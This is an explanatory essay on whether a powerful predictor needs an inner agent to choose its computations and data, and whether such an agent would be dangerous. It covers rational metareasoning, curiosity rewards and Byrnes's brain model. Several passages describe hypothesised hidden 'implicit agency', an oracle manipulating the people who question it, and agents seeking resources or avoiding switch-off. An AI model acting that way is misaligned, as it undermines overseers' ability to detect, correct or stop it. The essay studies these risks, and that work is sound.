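# Whether a powerful predictor needs an agent to build its model of the world, and whether that agent would be dangerous

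## What a world-model is and what it would mean for an agent to build it

A world-model is the part of an AI system that represents how the world works, which the system uses to predict what it will observe. Some researchers think a large enough predictor can build a very good world-model given only enough data. Others think some part of the system has to choose what to look at, what to think about and which ideas to pursue, and that this part may be an agent with goals. If so, a machine built only to understand the world could have reasons to gather resources or to stop people from switching it off.

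The term "world-model" comes from the engineering of agents. A recent survey, *World Models* (2026), traces it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who described a control system with an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. The survey defines a world-model as a model of how an environment changes and how those changes depend on what an agent does. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require only that a network represent the current state of the world in some nontrivial way, whether or not it can work out the effects of actions. Their looser definition is more useful here because the survey's definition already includes an agent. Neither definition is standard, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term still lacks a precise definition and that the evidence on whether networks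 learn such models is mixed.

### Learning from a hidden word

Large language models begin as predictors. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses this sentence as an illustration: "Electric force grows with charge size and decreases with distance squared." The training software hides everything after "charge", and the network gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software then computes an error, normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token, "size". A probability of 0.1 gives an error of 2.3, while a probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.7.

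The software then adjusts the network's weights, a very long list of numbers on which its behaviour depends. For each weight, it calculates how much the error would rise or fall if that number went up a little. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error, a method called gradient descent. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, the AI-safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) explains that this is practical because one pass forwards and one pass backwards through the network give the results for every weight at once, whereas nudging a million weights one by one would take a million and one runs. The software repeats the cycle over an enormous body of text.

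Nobody tells the network anything about electricity. But representing something about charges and distances is one way to get the errors down on physics texts, and gradient descent will tend to keep whatever gets them down. Li and colleagues give a well-known case from 2017, in which Alec Radford and others trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. They found a single neuron whose activity tracked whether the writer was pleased, as accurately as the best sentiment classifiers of the time. The likely reason is that happy and angry customers finish their sentences differently. (A later paper questioned how much that neuron contributes to the predictions, with unclear results.)

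Li and colleagues turn this into a definition. Write *W* for the world, here the reviewers and their moods; *α* for the process that turns it into data, here the writing of reviews; *f* for the network's intermediate calculations; and *g* for a simple readout, such as the activity of one neuron. The network contains a world-model if

g(f(α(W))) = φ(W),

where *φ* reduces the world to a simplified description, in this case the mood that a human reader would assign to the writer. The readout has to be simple, or almost anything would qualify. And for the model to count as learned, no equally simple readout may recover the same description from the raw text. A program that looks up every tic-tac-toe position in a table predicts the game perfectly and still has no model of it in any useful sense. The predictors in this dispute are supposed to cope with questions far from anything in their training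 data, where a table would be no help.

### Agents and reinforcement learning

An agent is a system that selects actions because of the results it expects from them. A chess program that calculates the likely replies and picks the move with the best outcome is an agent by this definition, though a narrow one. Actions can also be non-physical, such as spending the next second on one line of calculation instead of another.

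Designers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens choices according to their results. Byrnes describes a robot that moves a motor at random when first turned on. If the movement brings a reward, the robot will probably make it again. The reward is a score for what the movement did in the world. It doesn't show what the robot should have done instead, so the robot has to try things. A guess at the hidden word, by contrast, cannot change the text, which someone has already written. Byrnes calls this kind of guessing postdiction and uses it as part of his case that predictors are safe.

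Real systems mix the two methods. According to *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025), models are usually trained first to predict vast amounts of text, with reinforcement learning at the very end. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) even describes all the leading language models as reinforcement-learning agents that are penalized for straying from a purely predictive base model. A "pure predictor" is therefore either that base model or a machine that nobody has built yet.

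Reinforcement can also enter the prediction itself. Dong and colleagues had a model write out some reasoning before each guess, and rewarded it with 1 if the guess matched the text and 0 if it did not. Hatamizadeh and colleagues score the thought more finely. Their reward for a thought *c* is

r(c) = log p(next word | context, c) − log p̄(next word | context),

where *p̄* comes from a slowly updated copy of the same network that guesses without thinking first. If a thought raises the probability of "size" from 0.1 to 0.3, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. Thoughts have become actions here, and training strengthens the ones that pay off in better prediction.

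Training a model to choose its thoughts before it predicts does seem to improve its predictions. Dong and colleagues started from a 14-billion-parameter model. On the hardest words in a set of competition mathematics texts, it got 20.4% right when it guessed directly and only 1.4% when it reasoned first. After reinforcement training, it got 23.8% right when it reasoned first. That is a modest gain on one kind of text, for a model that had already learned to reason, and it doesn't show whether very good prediction requires a trained choice of thoughts.

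### Three claims that people run together

The argument that a predictor needs an agent, and that the agent would be dangerous, contains at least three claims:

1. A strong predictor must select among computations, since it cannot carry out every one that might help.
2. Whatever does the selecting is an agent with a goal.
3. The agent's goal concerns the outside world, beyond the computation it directs.

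Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, break an argument of this kind into steps, which makes it easy to see how someone could accept the need for selection and reject everything after it. The whole dispute is about the steps between the need for selection and the argument's conclusion.

Selection without an agent is common. Before training, Dong and colleagues ran a small model over the text and discarded every position where its uncertainty about the next word fell below a threshold, so that training focused on the hard words. This rule determined where the computing went without any prediction of the results. To show that an agent is needed, one has to argue that on hard enough problems no fixed rule or trained habit will choose well, and that the selector must look ahead to what each line of thought would yield.

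A goal can be very narrow. The chess program selects moves for their results, but it can only represent results as positions on a board. More processors would improve its play, but it can't take that into account. A selector inside a predictor might be similarly limited, ranking thoughts only by how accurate the next guess will be.

This is confusing because the predictor as a whole knows a great deal about the outside world. If it learned from human writing, it will represent governments, power stations and data centres, perhaps including the one it runs in. That knowledge belongs to the world-model and does not by itself give the selector a goal in the outside world. Cohen and Hutter grant that a selector would need to understand the outside world to predict the people in it, but they doubt that it would model its own choices as affecting that world.

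### An agent by design and an agent by accident

A model-building agent is one whose choices of observation, experiment or thought determine what a world-model learns. A robot vacuum cleaner is a small example. In a new flat, it drives around to fill in the blank parts of its floor plan, and software written by its makers decides where it goes next, which determines what the plan will contain. Byrnes expects human-level AI to have a similar structure, with the world-model as one "gear" inside a larger machine that plans and learns by reinforcement. The world-model itself learns entirely from prediction error and makes no decisions. Byrnes is slightly optimistic about making the world-model safe, but he thinks the whole machine would be dangerously misaligned by default.

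An inner agent, by contrast, is a goal-directed part that training produces inside a predictor without anyone designing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, compares this to human evolution in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). Natural selection shaped people by the single criterion of replication, and they ended up with psychological drives of their own. Someone who wants a biscuit, for example, is not working out how to spread their genes. Gradient descent likewise keeps whatever lowers the predictor's error, so it might keep a planner if planning improved the predictions. Human evolution shows that a blind process can produce agents, but it is much weaker evidence about how likely one is to arise in a next-word predictor, which never had to find food or stay alive.

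The difference matters for safety because the makers of the vacuum cleaner know where the agent is and can rewrite its goal, whereas the makers of a predictor might not know that it contained an agent. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call this "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and may be unable to detect from the system's stated outputs. They suspect that in present systems it comes from imitating human writing, which may bring in human drives, and from later training that rewards answers for their effect on the people who judge them.

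Some designs fall between the two cases. Hatamizadeh and colleagues deliberately reward useful thoughts, so they build the chooser intentionally. But one network with one set of weights both produces the thought and makes the prediction, so engineers have no separate part to inspect.

### The oracle proposal

This question began with an idea for avoiding agents. An agent with almost any goal will do better if it keeps running and has more resources, which is a good reason to worry about powerful ones. The alternative was to build an oracle, a system that only answers questions. *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on the discussion site LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. According to the LessWrong entry, they cautiously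 concluded that oracles are probably safer than unrestricted systems, but warned that an oracle might manipulate the people who question it. The entry lists the predictor as one type of oracle, which takes in a body of data and returns probabilities for further data.

Yudkowsky had by then heard the proposal many times, usually from people who assured him that the machine "wouldn't need any goals at all". He replied that it would need goals to decide how to think. If he is right, an oracle must have goals, even though its inventors wanted to build it without them.

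There are four positions in the debate over that reply. Yudkowsky holds that a strong question-answerer must have goals, and that an optimiser that powerful is dangerous unless it shares human values. Bengio and colleagues hold that the right training can produce a predictor with no goals, and they put whatever agency a system needs into separate code that people can audit. Cohen and Hutter argue, about predictors that learn to imitate people, that even if an agent did direct the predictor's attention, it would not think of its choices as affecting anything outside the computation. Others accept that an agent has to build the model and may care about the world, and they look for a way to design its goals so that it does not interfere with its off-switch.

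## The argument that a strong predictor must choose what to think about

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky replies to the oracle proposal by listing the work a question-answerer has to do before it answers. It has to plan what knowledge to acquire, distil what it takes in, pick an answer out of all possible responses, and improve its own code until it is very intelligent. Each task has vastly more ways to go wrong than right. For example, a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10^43 ten-word strings, and hardly any of them answer a given question. Yudkowsky concludes that the machine needs a goal of answering questions, and that this goal will produce subgoals such as finding efficient ways to solve problems and getting the information it needs.

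He thinks people miss this because they don't notice their own goals when a question is easy. If someone asks you the time and you look at your watch and say "7:30", you don't feel as if you wanted anything. But most of the effort behind that answer came earlier, when you learned to turn your head as a baby and when you bought the watch.

The watch also shows a weakness in the argument. It gives the right time without having any goals, because the watchmaker had them. A pocket calculator that multiplies two ten-digit numbers finds the one right answer among some 10^20 candidates, and nobody thinks it is planning. A rare and correct output shows that a lot of optimisation happened at some point, but the designers or the training process may have done it long before anyone asked the question. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this, saying readers can quibble about terminology as long as they accept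 that powerful optimisation has to be there. But whether the running machine is still optimising matters a great deal for safety.

Yudkowsky says it is hard to specify a goal that would keep a machine an oracle, though he doesn't say that an oracle is impossible. If the goal were to answer as many questions as possible, the machine might fill the universe with tiny users asking tiny questions. If its designers forbade every effect on the world except through its answers, it could not comply, since even a spinning hard drive exerts a slight gravitational pull on things outside the room. Both examples assume that the machine already has a goal concerning the outside world, but the need to choose what to think about might not give it one.

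### What a thought is worth

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald put the choice of computation into mathematical form in a 1991 book. Their theory, called rational metareasoning, treats each computation as something that a system can buy. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the theory to current systems. At any moment, the system has some beliefs *b* and could simply take the action that looks best. If it first performs a computation *c*, it will end up with new beliefs *b′*, and perhaps a different action will look best. The value of the computation is

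VOC(c) = E[max U(a | b′)] − max U(a | b) − cost(c),

where *U* is the expected usefulness of an action *a*, "max" picks the best action, and *E* averages over the beliefs that the computation might produce. In other words, it is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of thinking. When no computation has a positive value, the system should stop thinking and act.

Suppose a predictor has to answer a yes/no question and starts out 60% confident in "yes". A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, so answering "yes" immediately has an expected score of 0.60. Before answering, it could consider thought A, which points to the right answer 90% of the time, or thought B, which does so 60% of the time. Considering either one lowers the score by 0.05.

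| | Thought A | Thought B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the thought points to "yes" | 58% | 52% |
| Probability of "yes" if it does | 93% | 69% |
| Probability of "yes" if it points to "no" | 14% | 50% |
| Accuracy of the best answer afterwards | 90% | 60% |
| Value after subtracting the cost | 0.25 | −0.05 |

The predictor should follow A whichever way it points, so A is worth 0.90 − 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.25. If B points to "no", the two answers become equally likely, and the predictor may as well stay with "yes". B therefore can't improve the answer, and running it would lose 0.05. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, a student's summary of one of Russell and Wefald's chapters, gives two reasons not to compute, both of which apply to B: the time used may outweigh the gain, or the computation may be unable to make a difference.

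This result depends on how the answers are scored. Under the logarithmic error used in language-model training, B is slightly useful because it makes the predictor's confidence more accurate. It lowers the expected error by about 0.02, compared with about 0.36 for A. If using B carried a penalty of 0.01, the predictor should use it when the probability is scored, but skip it when only the yes or no is scored.

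Thoughts can also be worth more together than separately. Suppose we still deduct 0.01 for each thought, go back to scoring only yes or no, and add a second thought that is as good as B and whose errors are independent of B's. Neither is worth having alone, so a selector that looks only one thought ahead would choose neither. But if both point to "no", then "no" becomes the better answer, and having both thoughts raises accuracy from 60% to 64.8%. After we deduct 0.02 for the two thoughts, the pair is worth 0.028.

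Looking further ahead means comparing sequences of thoughts, and there are far too many to compare them all. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best sequence is intractable, but that short-sighted selection rules have still outperformed no selection. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, trained a selector instead. A computation's benefit is at least what it would be if the system had to answer straight afterwards, and at most the benefit of learning everything relevant for certain. They used these two bounds because they are easier to estimate than the benefit itself. For thought B, the bounds are 0 and 0.40.

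The mathematics gives good reason to think that a strong predictor must select among computations. But it describes what an ideal selector would choose, and a real one could make the same choices without doing the calculation. *Do the right thing* (Furcy, 1999), another student summary, says that Russell and Wefald themselves stressed compilation, which turns knowledge that a system would otherwise have to reason with into a form it can use more quickly.

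### Rules and habits that also select

In the example, one line of code is enough to decide whether to use thought A: "Use A if your confidence is below 85%." A gives 90% accuracy and carries a penalty of 0.05, so it is worth using exactly when the predictor starts below 85%. The rule agrees with the formula on every question of this kind, although it contains no estimate of what A will yield, because whoever wrote it did that calculation in advance. Since the rule is fixed, it will go wrong if A becomes less reliable or its penalty rises.

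Training can also produce a selector. Nearly all language models contain attention layers, which determine how much each earlier word contributes to the processing of the current one. The layer gives each earlier word a score *s* and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of word i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j).

In the earlier physics example, the network had to predict "size" after "Electric force grows with charge". If "charge" scores 2, "force" and "grows" score 0, and we ignore the other words, the layer gives "charge" 79% of the weight and splits the rest between the other two. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, treats this weighting as an action, a choice of which parts of the input to work on. However, a standard attention layer scores every word, so it saves no work by ignoring some. A mixture-of-experts model does skip work, because a small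 router sends each word to a few of its many sub-networks and leaves the others idle.

An attention layer or a router doesn't need to represent what would happen if it chose differently. Gradient descent adjusted its weights to favor the kinds of choices that lowered the error during training, and the layer or router keeps making them. Neither is an agent by the definition used here, because neither selects anything based on predicted results.

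Psychologists make a similar distinction in animals. A rat might press a lever because it expects food, or only because pressing has brought food before. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, quotes Anthony Dickinson's view that two separable processes control this kind of behaviour, one goal-directed and one habitual. The standard test is to make the food worthless, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill, and then see whether it keeps pressing.

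The same test would work on a selector of thoughts. An experimenter could set the penalty for using B at 0.01 and tell the system that it will now be scored on its probability, not just its yes-or-no answer. A selector that calculates the value of its thoughts would start using B at once, while the one-line rule would behave as before until someone rewrote it. The experimenter would have to test the whole system, because many layers of simple selection could add up to something that plans, as the simple steps of a chess program do.

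### Predicting a researcher

Some AI-safety researchers have tried to say which predictions need planning and which ones a network could learn directly. One rough cutoff is that engineers can directly train a network to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second, such as recognising a face. Weather forecasting is harder, because a very good forecaster might have to decide whether to use its computing power on a detailed simulation of the clouds over one region. But that decision takes only primitive planning, and a network could probably learn to make it if engineers rewarded the network whenever the simulation improved the forecast.

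The argument's most demanding case is predicting a person who does novel research for more than an hour. Researchers use each thought to decide what to think about next. Suppose a mathematician answers a hard question by breaking it into parts. To predict her answer, a machine would probably have to break the question into parts too, though not necessarily the same ones. If it chose unhelpful parts, it would run out of computing before it could predict her answer. Simulating her whole brain would avoid this problem but take far too much computing. So a machine that reliably predicted her answer with a realistic amount of computing would have to be about as good as she is at deciding what to think about.

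One objection is that a rough model of a person is often good enough. Someone can predict that a colleague will go for coffee at eleven without knowing much about her brain. But a rough model doesn't help much in predicting the content of a discovery, since a machine that could state the result in advance would already have found it. A better objection is that a predictor could spread its probability over many possible results and still be well calibrated. The case for planning therefore applies only to a predictor that people expect to get the research right, though that is what would make it valuable.

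A critic in a comment thread on *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* objects to picturing a predictor as an agent trapped in a box and told to make predictions. The critic says that engineers fit a model to past observations and then extend it to new ones. The reply is that the best-fitting model is likely to be a consequentialist, meaning a system that picks its steps by their expected results, because such systems are more general than collections of habits. This seems plausible for hour-long research. But gradient descent finds a model it can reach by small steps from its starting point, rather than searching all possible models for the best one, and on most text a large stock of habits may be easier to reach than a planner.

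The researchers also disagreed about whether engineers would have to understand planning in order to build such a predictor. They probably wouldn't, because a network can learn to predict weather without built-in faculties for weather, and training might produce planning in the same way. This makes the safety problem worse, because nobody would understand how the resulting planner worked, however capable it was. It might be excellent at planning but only fairly good at guessing what people are aiming at. During training it would usually guess the aim correctly and so look accurate, but on a new question it could produce an excellent plan for the wrong aim. The worry is about predictors that are good but imperfect, since a perfectly accurate one would not do this. The researcher who made this argument was not confident that it works.

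Part of the discussion is out of date because it assumed that ordinary neural networks could only recognise shallow patterns and could not decide what to think about. Models that write out their reasoning now do this to some extent, including the one that Dong and colleagues rewarded for thoughts that led to correct guesses, so the disagreement has shifted. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, both participants agree that an AI would need some goal-directedness to complete a six-month machine-learning project by the methods a human uses, but they disagree about whether it would pursue a single fixed goal in every context.

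### Choosing data and acting in the world

Gwern makes a broader claim in reply to Holden Karnofsky, who proposed that advanced AI could be a "tool" like Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it. An agent would also drive the car. Gwern argues that agents will beat tools even at understanding things, because the methods that learn how to act can also learn what to compute, which data to train on and how to design the network. He counts all of these as actions, along with actions in the outside world. But these kinds of action have very different implications for safety, and the evidence for each is different too.

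The evidence that choosing training data helps is strong. A network that learns from 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat will learn to answer "dog", and would do better if it could ask for more cats. Gwern cites a theoretical result for a toy problem, in which choosing the examples cuts the number needed for an error rate of *ε* from the order of 1/*ε* to the order of log(1/*ε*). Suppose a learner has to find the point on a line where the labels change from "no" to "yes". To locate it to within 1% of the line's length, it needs on the order of a hundred randomly placed examples, but only seven if it always asks about the midpoint of the stretch that is still uncertain. Always asking about the midpoint is a fixed rule that no one would be afraid of, so the gain from choosing data is not by itself a reason to expect an agent.

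Gwern's main example of action in the world is AlphaGo, the Go program. It first learned to predict the moves in human games and then played against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman strength. Self-play let it explore positions that never occurred in the human games, but its objective also changed from predicting moves to winning. The example shows that a predictor of human moves is not the best player, but it doesn't show whether acting would have made AlphaGo a better predictor.

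His example of a robot arm is more to the point. A dataset of random arm movements would contain almost no successful grips, so a passive learner could study it forever without finding out how to grip anything. A robot that tries its best guess, sees what happens and tries again can get there. Something had to seek out the informative movements, though it could have been another robot or a person whose recordings the learner later studied. (Curiosity, which rewards an agent for this kind of search, is one way to automate it.)

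Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to only communicate, which makes it a tool, so the best agent can't be worse than the best tool. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof holds, but it doesn't show how much better the best agent can be, and a tool could be somewhat worse and still predict very well.

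He also makes an economic argument. If a human overseer takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, improving the program can at most double its speed, so the firm will want to remove the overseer. This is a good reason to expect companies to build agents, but it has no bearing on whether a predictor needs one.

### What turns selection into an agent with a goal

The one-line rule about thought A selects a computation without having a goal. To be an agent, the system would also need a model of what each available thought is likely to yield, and a ranking of those results that it uses to choose. Russell and Wefald's formula contains both. A predictor that actually ran the formula would be an agent, and Yudkowsky would be right that it had a goal. But the goal would be to get a better answer with less computation, and the only options in the example are thought A, thought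 B and answering now.

Like the chess program, this selector would do better with more computing power but couldn't try to get it unless "obtain another processor" were among its options and it could work out how that option would affect its answers. Its ranking would also have to take later questions into account, because a processor that arrives tomorrow can't improve today's answer. Arbital, an online reference on AI alignment, illustrates this wider kind of reasoning with an example in which a chess move wins a game, the game wins a tournament, the prize money pays for a rental car, and someone drives the car to the supermarket to get milk.

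The number of options depends on the system. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), a podcast interview, Kulveit describes a base language model in training as an odd case of a system that receives inputs without acting to change them. Programs that operate a computer through its screen are at the other extreme. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies Russell and Wefald's comparison of benefit and cost to these programs. It notes that getting an observation may require interacting with the environment, and that a tool may return information and carry out actions in the same step. Such a program may therefore act on the world just by seeking more information.

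Engineers can read the list of options in a selector they wrote, but not in an inner agent. Training could in principle connect an inner agent's choices to the network's information about processors and data centres, though Cohen and Hutter doubt this step. The argument from limited computation does not settle the matter, because it shows only that the selector would have a use for more computing, not that it would ever consider how to get it.

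## How curiosity, attention and planning teach an agent new concepts

Choosing its own data helps a learner most when it needs a precise answer. In the earlier example, a learner is looking for the point on a line where the labels change from "no" to "yes". To locate that point to within 0.001 of the line's length, a passive learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples. A learner that always asks about the midpoint of the uncertain stretch needs 10, because each answer halves the stretch and 2^10 is 1,024. For each further decimal place, the passive learner needs ten times as many examples, while the other learner needs only three or four more questions.

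Most of the passive learner's examples teach it nothing new because they fall where it already knows the answer. After 1,000 examples, the uncertain stretch covers about 0.2% of the line on average, so the next example has about a 1 in 500 chance of falling inside it.

With halving, though, one wrong label sends the learner into the wrong half for good. If 10% of labels are wrong, the learner has only a 35% chance of getting ten correct labels in a row. Asking each question three times and going with the majority raises that chance to 75%, but takes 30 questions instead of ten.

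A more serious problem is that the learner has to know in advance that the labels change exactly once. Suppose the label is "yes" only between 0.3 and 0.4. The learner asks about 0.5, gets "no", and from then on looks only to the right, so it concludes that the change comes at the far end of the line. With 1,000 random examples, it would have seen about 100 from the "yes" stretch. Good questions help a learner choose among possibilities it can already represent, and these don't yet include a new concept.

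### What an experiment is worth

The expected information gain of an experiment is the amount of uncertainty that it will remove on average. Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures uncertainty in bits, where *p* is the probability of each possibility. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If *θ* is the truth that the learner wants to know and *y* is the outcome of experiment *e*, the gain is

IG(e) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y)],

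or the entropy now minus the average entropy after seeing the outcome.

Suppose a lamp has stopped working. You think there is a 50% chance that the bulb has burned out, a 25% chance that the fuse has blown and a 25% chance that the switch is broken, which comes to 1.5 bits of uncertainty. You could put in a new bulb. Half the time the lamp will light and you will know the cause. Otherwise the fuse and the switch will be equally likely, leaving one bit. On average half a bit remains, so you expect to gain 1 bit of information. Or you could check whether the other lamps on the same fuse still work. If they don't, the fuse is the cause. If they do, the bulb is twice as likely as the switch to be the cause, and 0.92 bits remain. You expect to gain 0.81 bits from this check, so trying a new bulb is more informative.

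An equivalent formula is often easier to use:

IG(e) = H(y) − E[H(y | θ)].

The first term is your uncertainty about the outcome, and the second is the uncertainty you would still have if you knew the truth. For both lamp experiments the second term is zero, because someone who knew the cause could predict the outcome exactly. If you tossed a coin instead, you couldn't predict how it would land, and knowing what was wrong with the lamp wouldn't help, so both terms would be 1 and the gain would be 1 − 1 = 0.

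Unlike Russell and Wefald's value of computation, information gain ignores how much time or effort an action takes and whether the information is useful. You should probably glance at the other lamps before looking for a new bulb, because glancing is much quicker. Counting the threads in the lampshade would give you plenty of information, but it wouldn't help you fix the lamp.

### Rewards for curiosity

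A robot exploring a house can't list its hypotheses like this, because its world-model is a network with perhaps millions of weights, and every setting of those weights is a different hypothesis. Designers therefore choose a simpler quantity as a curiosity reward and use reinforcement learning to train the robot to maximize it.

The simplest choice is to give the robot a reward equal to its prediction error on whatever it sees next, so it learns to look for surprises. Suppose it finds a toy that lights up red or green depending on which button it presses, and a screen that turns black or white at random every second. At first the robot gives each of the toy's colours a probability of 0.5, for an error of 0.69 (again the negative logarithm of the probability). With practice it gives the right colour a probability of 0.99, and the error falls to 0.01. Its error on the screen stays at 0.69 because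 no predictor can do better on a random screen. So the robot leaves the toy once it understands it and stares at the screen forever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose early control system included a world-model, proposed rewarding learning progress instead:

r = error of the old model − error of the new model,

with both errors measured on the same data. If the first round of practice with the toy raises the probability of the right colour from 0.5 to 0.8, the error falls from 0.69 to 0.22 and the reward is 0.47. Watching the screen produces no lasting fall in error and earns nothing.

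A learner guided by its learning progress can mistake a hard subject for noise. Someone reading a mathematics textbook in a language they have just started learning may get no better at predicting the next sentence for weeks, so they would stop reading if they checked their progress every minute.

A method from 2020 called Plan2Explore rewards disagreement. It trains several small predictors on the same data, starting from different random weights, and the reward for an action is the variance of their predictions:

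r = (1/K) Σ (prediction_k − average)²,

where *K* is the number of predictors. Suppose five predictors give "red" probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 for a button that the robot has never pressed. The variance is 0.076. On the random screen, all five eventually settle near 0.5, and the variance falls to almost nothing. The predictors stand in for hypotheses, so the method approximates information gain. By the second formula above, pressing the button is worth about 0.25 bits, and another look at the screen is worth nothing.

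| Reward | Toy, before practice | Toy, once learned | Random screen, after long watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Learning progress | 0.47 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Disagreement | 0.076 | about 0 | about 0 |

The robot has to act before it can measure its error or its progress, but it can calculate how much its predictors disagree about an action it has only imagined. Plan2Explore uses its world-model to imagine sequences of actions and learns to go where its predictors would disagree most. It will still miss anything all the predictors get wrong in the same way. For example, five copies of the halving learner would have agreed that there was nothing of interest between 0.3 and 0.4.

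A robot that explores like this is an agent, since it selects actions for the results it expects. Those results are observations, which it can get by moving around and handling things, so its goal is broader than that of a selector that ranks thoughts by the accuracy of the next guess. Byrnes (2021), in *My AGI Threat Model*, thinks a human-level system may need curiosity to learn and figure things out. But he worries about rewarding something that nobody wants for its own sake, because the goals this will produce are very hard to predict. He mentions, for example, a system that loves inventing and solving ever harder mathematics problems.

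### Learning without looking

People also learn without new observations, for example by explaining something to themselves, running a mental simulation, drawing an analogy or reasoning. The cognitive scientist Tania Lombrozo calls this "learning by thinking" and argues that artificial minds can do it too.

Real reasoners can learn by thinking, even without new information, because they haven't had time to draw every conclusion from what they already know. For example, someone who knows what odd numbers are can work out that the product of two odd numbers is always odd, even though what they knew already implied it. An ideal reasoner couldn't learn this way, because it would already have drawn every such conclusion.

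In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes describes opening a parcel expecting a book and finding a screwdriver. The surprise immediately updates your world-model to put a screwdriver in the box. You may still wonder why you got one, and after some thought you may work it out. He calls this second change updating on no data, but adds that one could also see it as one part of the world-model incorrectly predicting what another part contains. On that reading, prediction error could still correct the model, but something has to turn your attention to the parcel, rather than some other topic, before the two parts can be compared.

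### Byrnes's Thought Generator

Byrnes has a theory of how brains choose what to think about, which he presents as his own belief rather than a consensus in neuroscience. He divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, including the cortex, and a "Steering Subsystem" of mostly innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

The Thought Generator, which is roughly the cortex, produces a thought, such as a memory or a plan. The Thought Assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of small predictors, then each estimate one thing about it. If the thought is "I'm going to eat sweets right now", one assessor predicts a sweet taste. The Steering Subsystem can't interpret the thought itself, but it can use these estimates. It combines them with information about pain, hunger and so on into a single signal called valence, which represents how good or bad the thought is overall. A good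 thought stays and can move muscles and call up follow-up thoughts, while the Thought Generator drops a bad one and produces another.

One of the assessors estimates the valence directly, and the Steering Subsystem often uses that estimate but can override it. For example, when an animal is short of salt, the Steering Subsystem will favour going ahead if another assessor predicts the taste of salt, even if the animal has learned to expect something unpleasant in that situation.

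In this theory, the world-model learns from prediction error, and reinforcement trains the choice of thoughts. Predictive learning limits what you can think. For example, you can't make yourself see a cat on an empty desk, or imagine a spherical octagon that is both spinning and static. Within those limits, you could still recall a holiday or decide to stand up, and Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning determines which you do. Some attention is involuntary, though, such as when you are so itchy that it's hard to think about anything else. The assessors also learn by a kind of prediction, correcting their estimates when the real signals arrive.

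In 2021 Byrnes placed the purely predictive part roughly in the regions of the neocortex outside the frontal lobes. His later description puts both the world-model and the part that makes choices in the Thought Generator. When a reader suggested drawing sensory prediction as a separate box, he replied that it was a core function of the Thought Generator, loosely like next-word prediction in a language model. *My AGI Threat Model* describes a design with separate modules for the world-model, the planner and the learned values, but a machine closer to the brain might not divide so clearly, which would make it harder to copy the world-model without the agent.

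### How comparing thoughts leads to new ideas

Byrnes thinks much decision-making consists of having one thought after another and comparing them. For example, you think "I'll go to the gym", then "what if I went to the café instead?" According to him, you can't fully entertain both at once because each is a pattern of activity across almost the whole cortex, and the two would interfere. If the second thought seems worse, it fades, and the first may come back. Rats seem to do something similar at a fork in a maze, where recordings from the hippocampus show them imagining one route and then the other.

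He suggests that this could have evolved from something much simpler. Some bacteria swim in a straight line and occasionally tumble into a random new direction. They tumble less often while conditions are improving, so on average they move towards better places, without predicting where they are going. Evolution could have added better ways of judging the current direction and picking the next one, until the "directions" included every thought a person can have.

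Sequences of thoughts can reach ideas that were never in the input because each thought that survives changes which thoughts can follow it. To get far, however, the system needs to recognise a promising step long before it pays off. In Byrnes's 2021 design, a learned value function gives every concept in the world-model a value, including abstract ones such as "differentiate both sides of the equation". He assumes that it learns by some extension of temporal-difference learning, whose basic rule is

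V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here *V(s)* is the value of the current thought or situation, *s′* is the one that follows, *r* is any reward received on the way, *α* sets the speed of learning and *γ* slightly discounts what comes later. His example is a system that is trying to invent a better microscope and notices that a smaller laser would make this possible. Suppose the microscope has a value of 1 and the laser starts at 0, with *α* at 0.5, *γ* at 0.9 and no reward on the way. The first time thinking about the laser leads to the microscope, the laser's value rises to 0.45. The second time it rises to 0.675, and with repetition it approaches 0.9. The system will then work on lasers even though nobody rewarded it for one.

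Values can attach only to concepts that the system already has. Byrnes points out that you can't like a pattern you have never conceived of, or make plans to bring it about. So whenever such an agent invents a concept, it also gains a possible new goal. A system that learns which thoughts are fruitful can also give credit to the wrong thought. Byrnes mentions a similar mistake by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and took the feeling for love when she was actually coming down with flu.

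### Byrnes's case for reinforcement learning

Byrnes once hoped that a predictor trained entirely by self-supervised learning could become a safe human-level AI. He gave up this hope because he came to think such a system could not answer hard questions or build new knowledge. Some answers simply come to mind, and he thought GPT-3 produced its answers this way. Harder questions require a system to break the problem down, brainstorm and abandon dead ends, and to learn when to do each.

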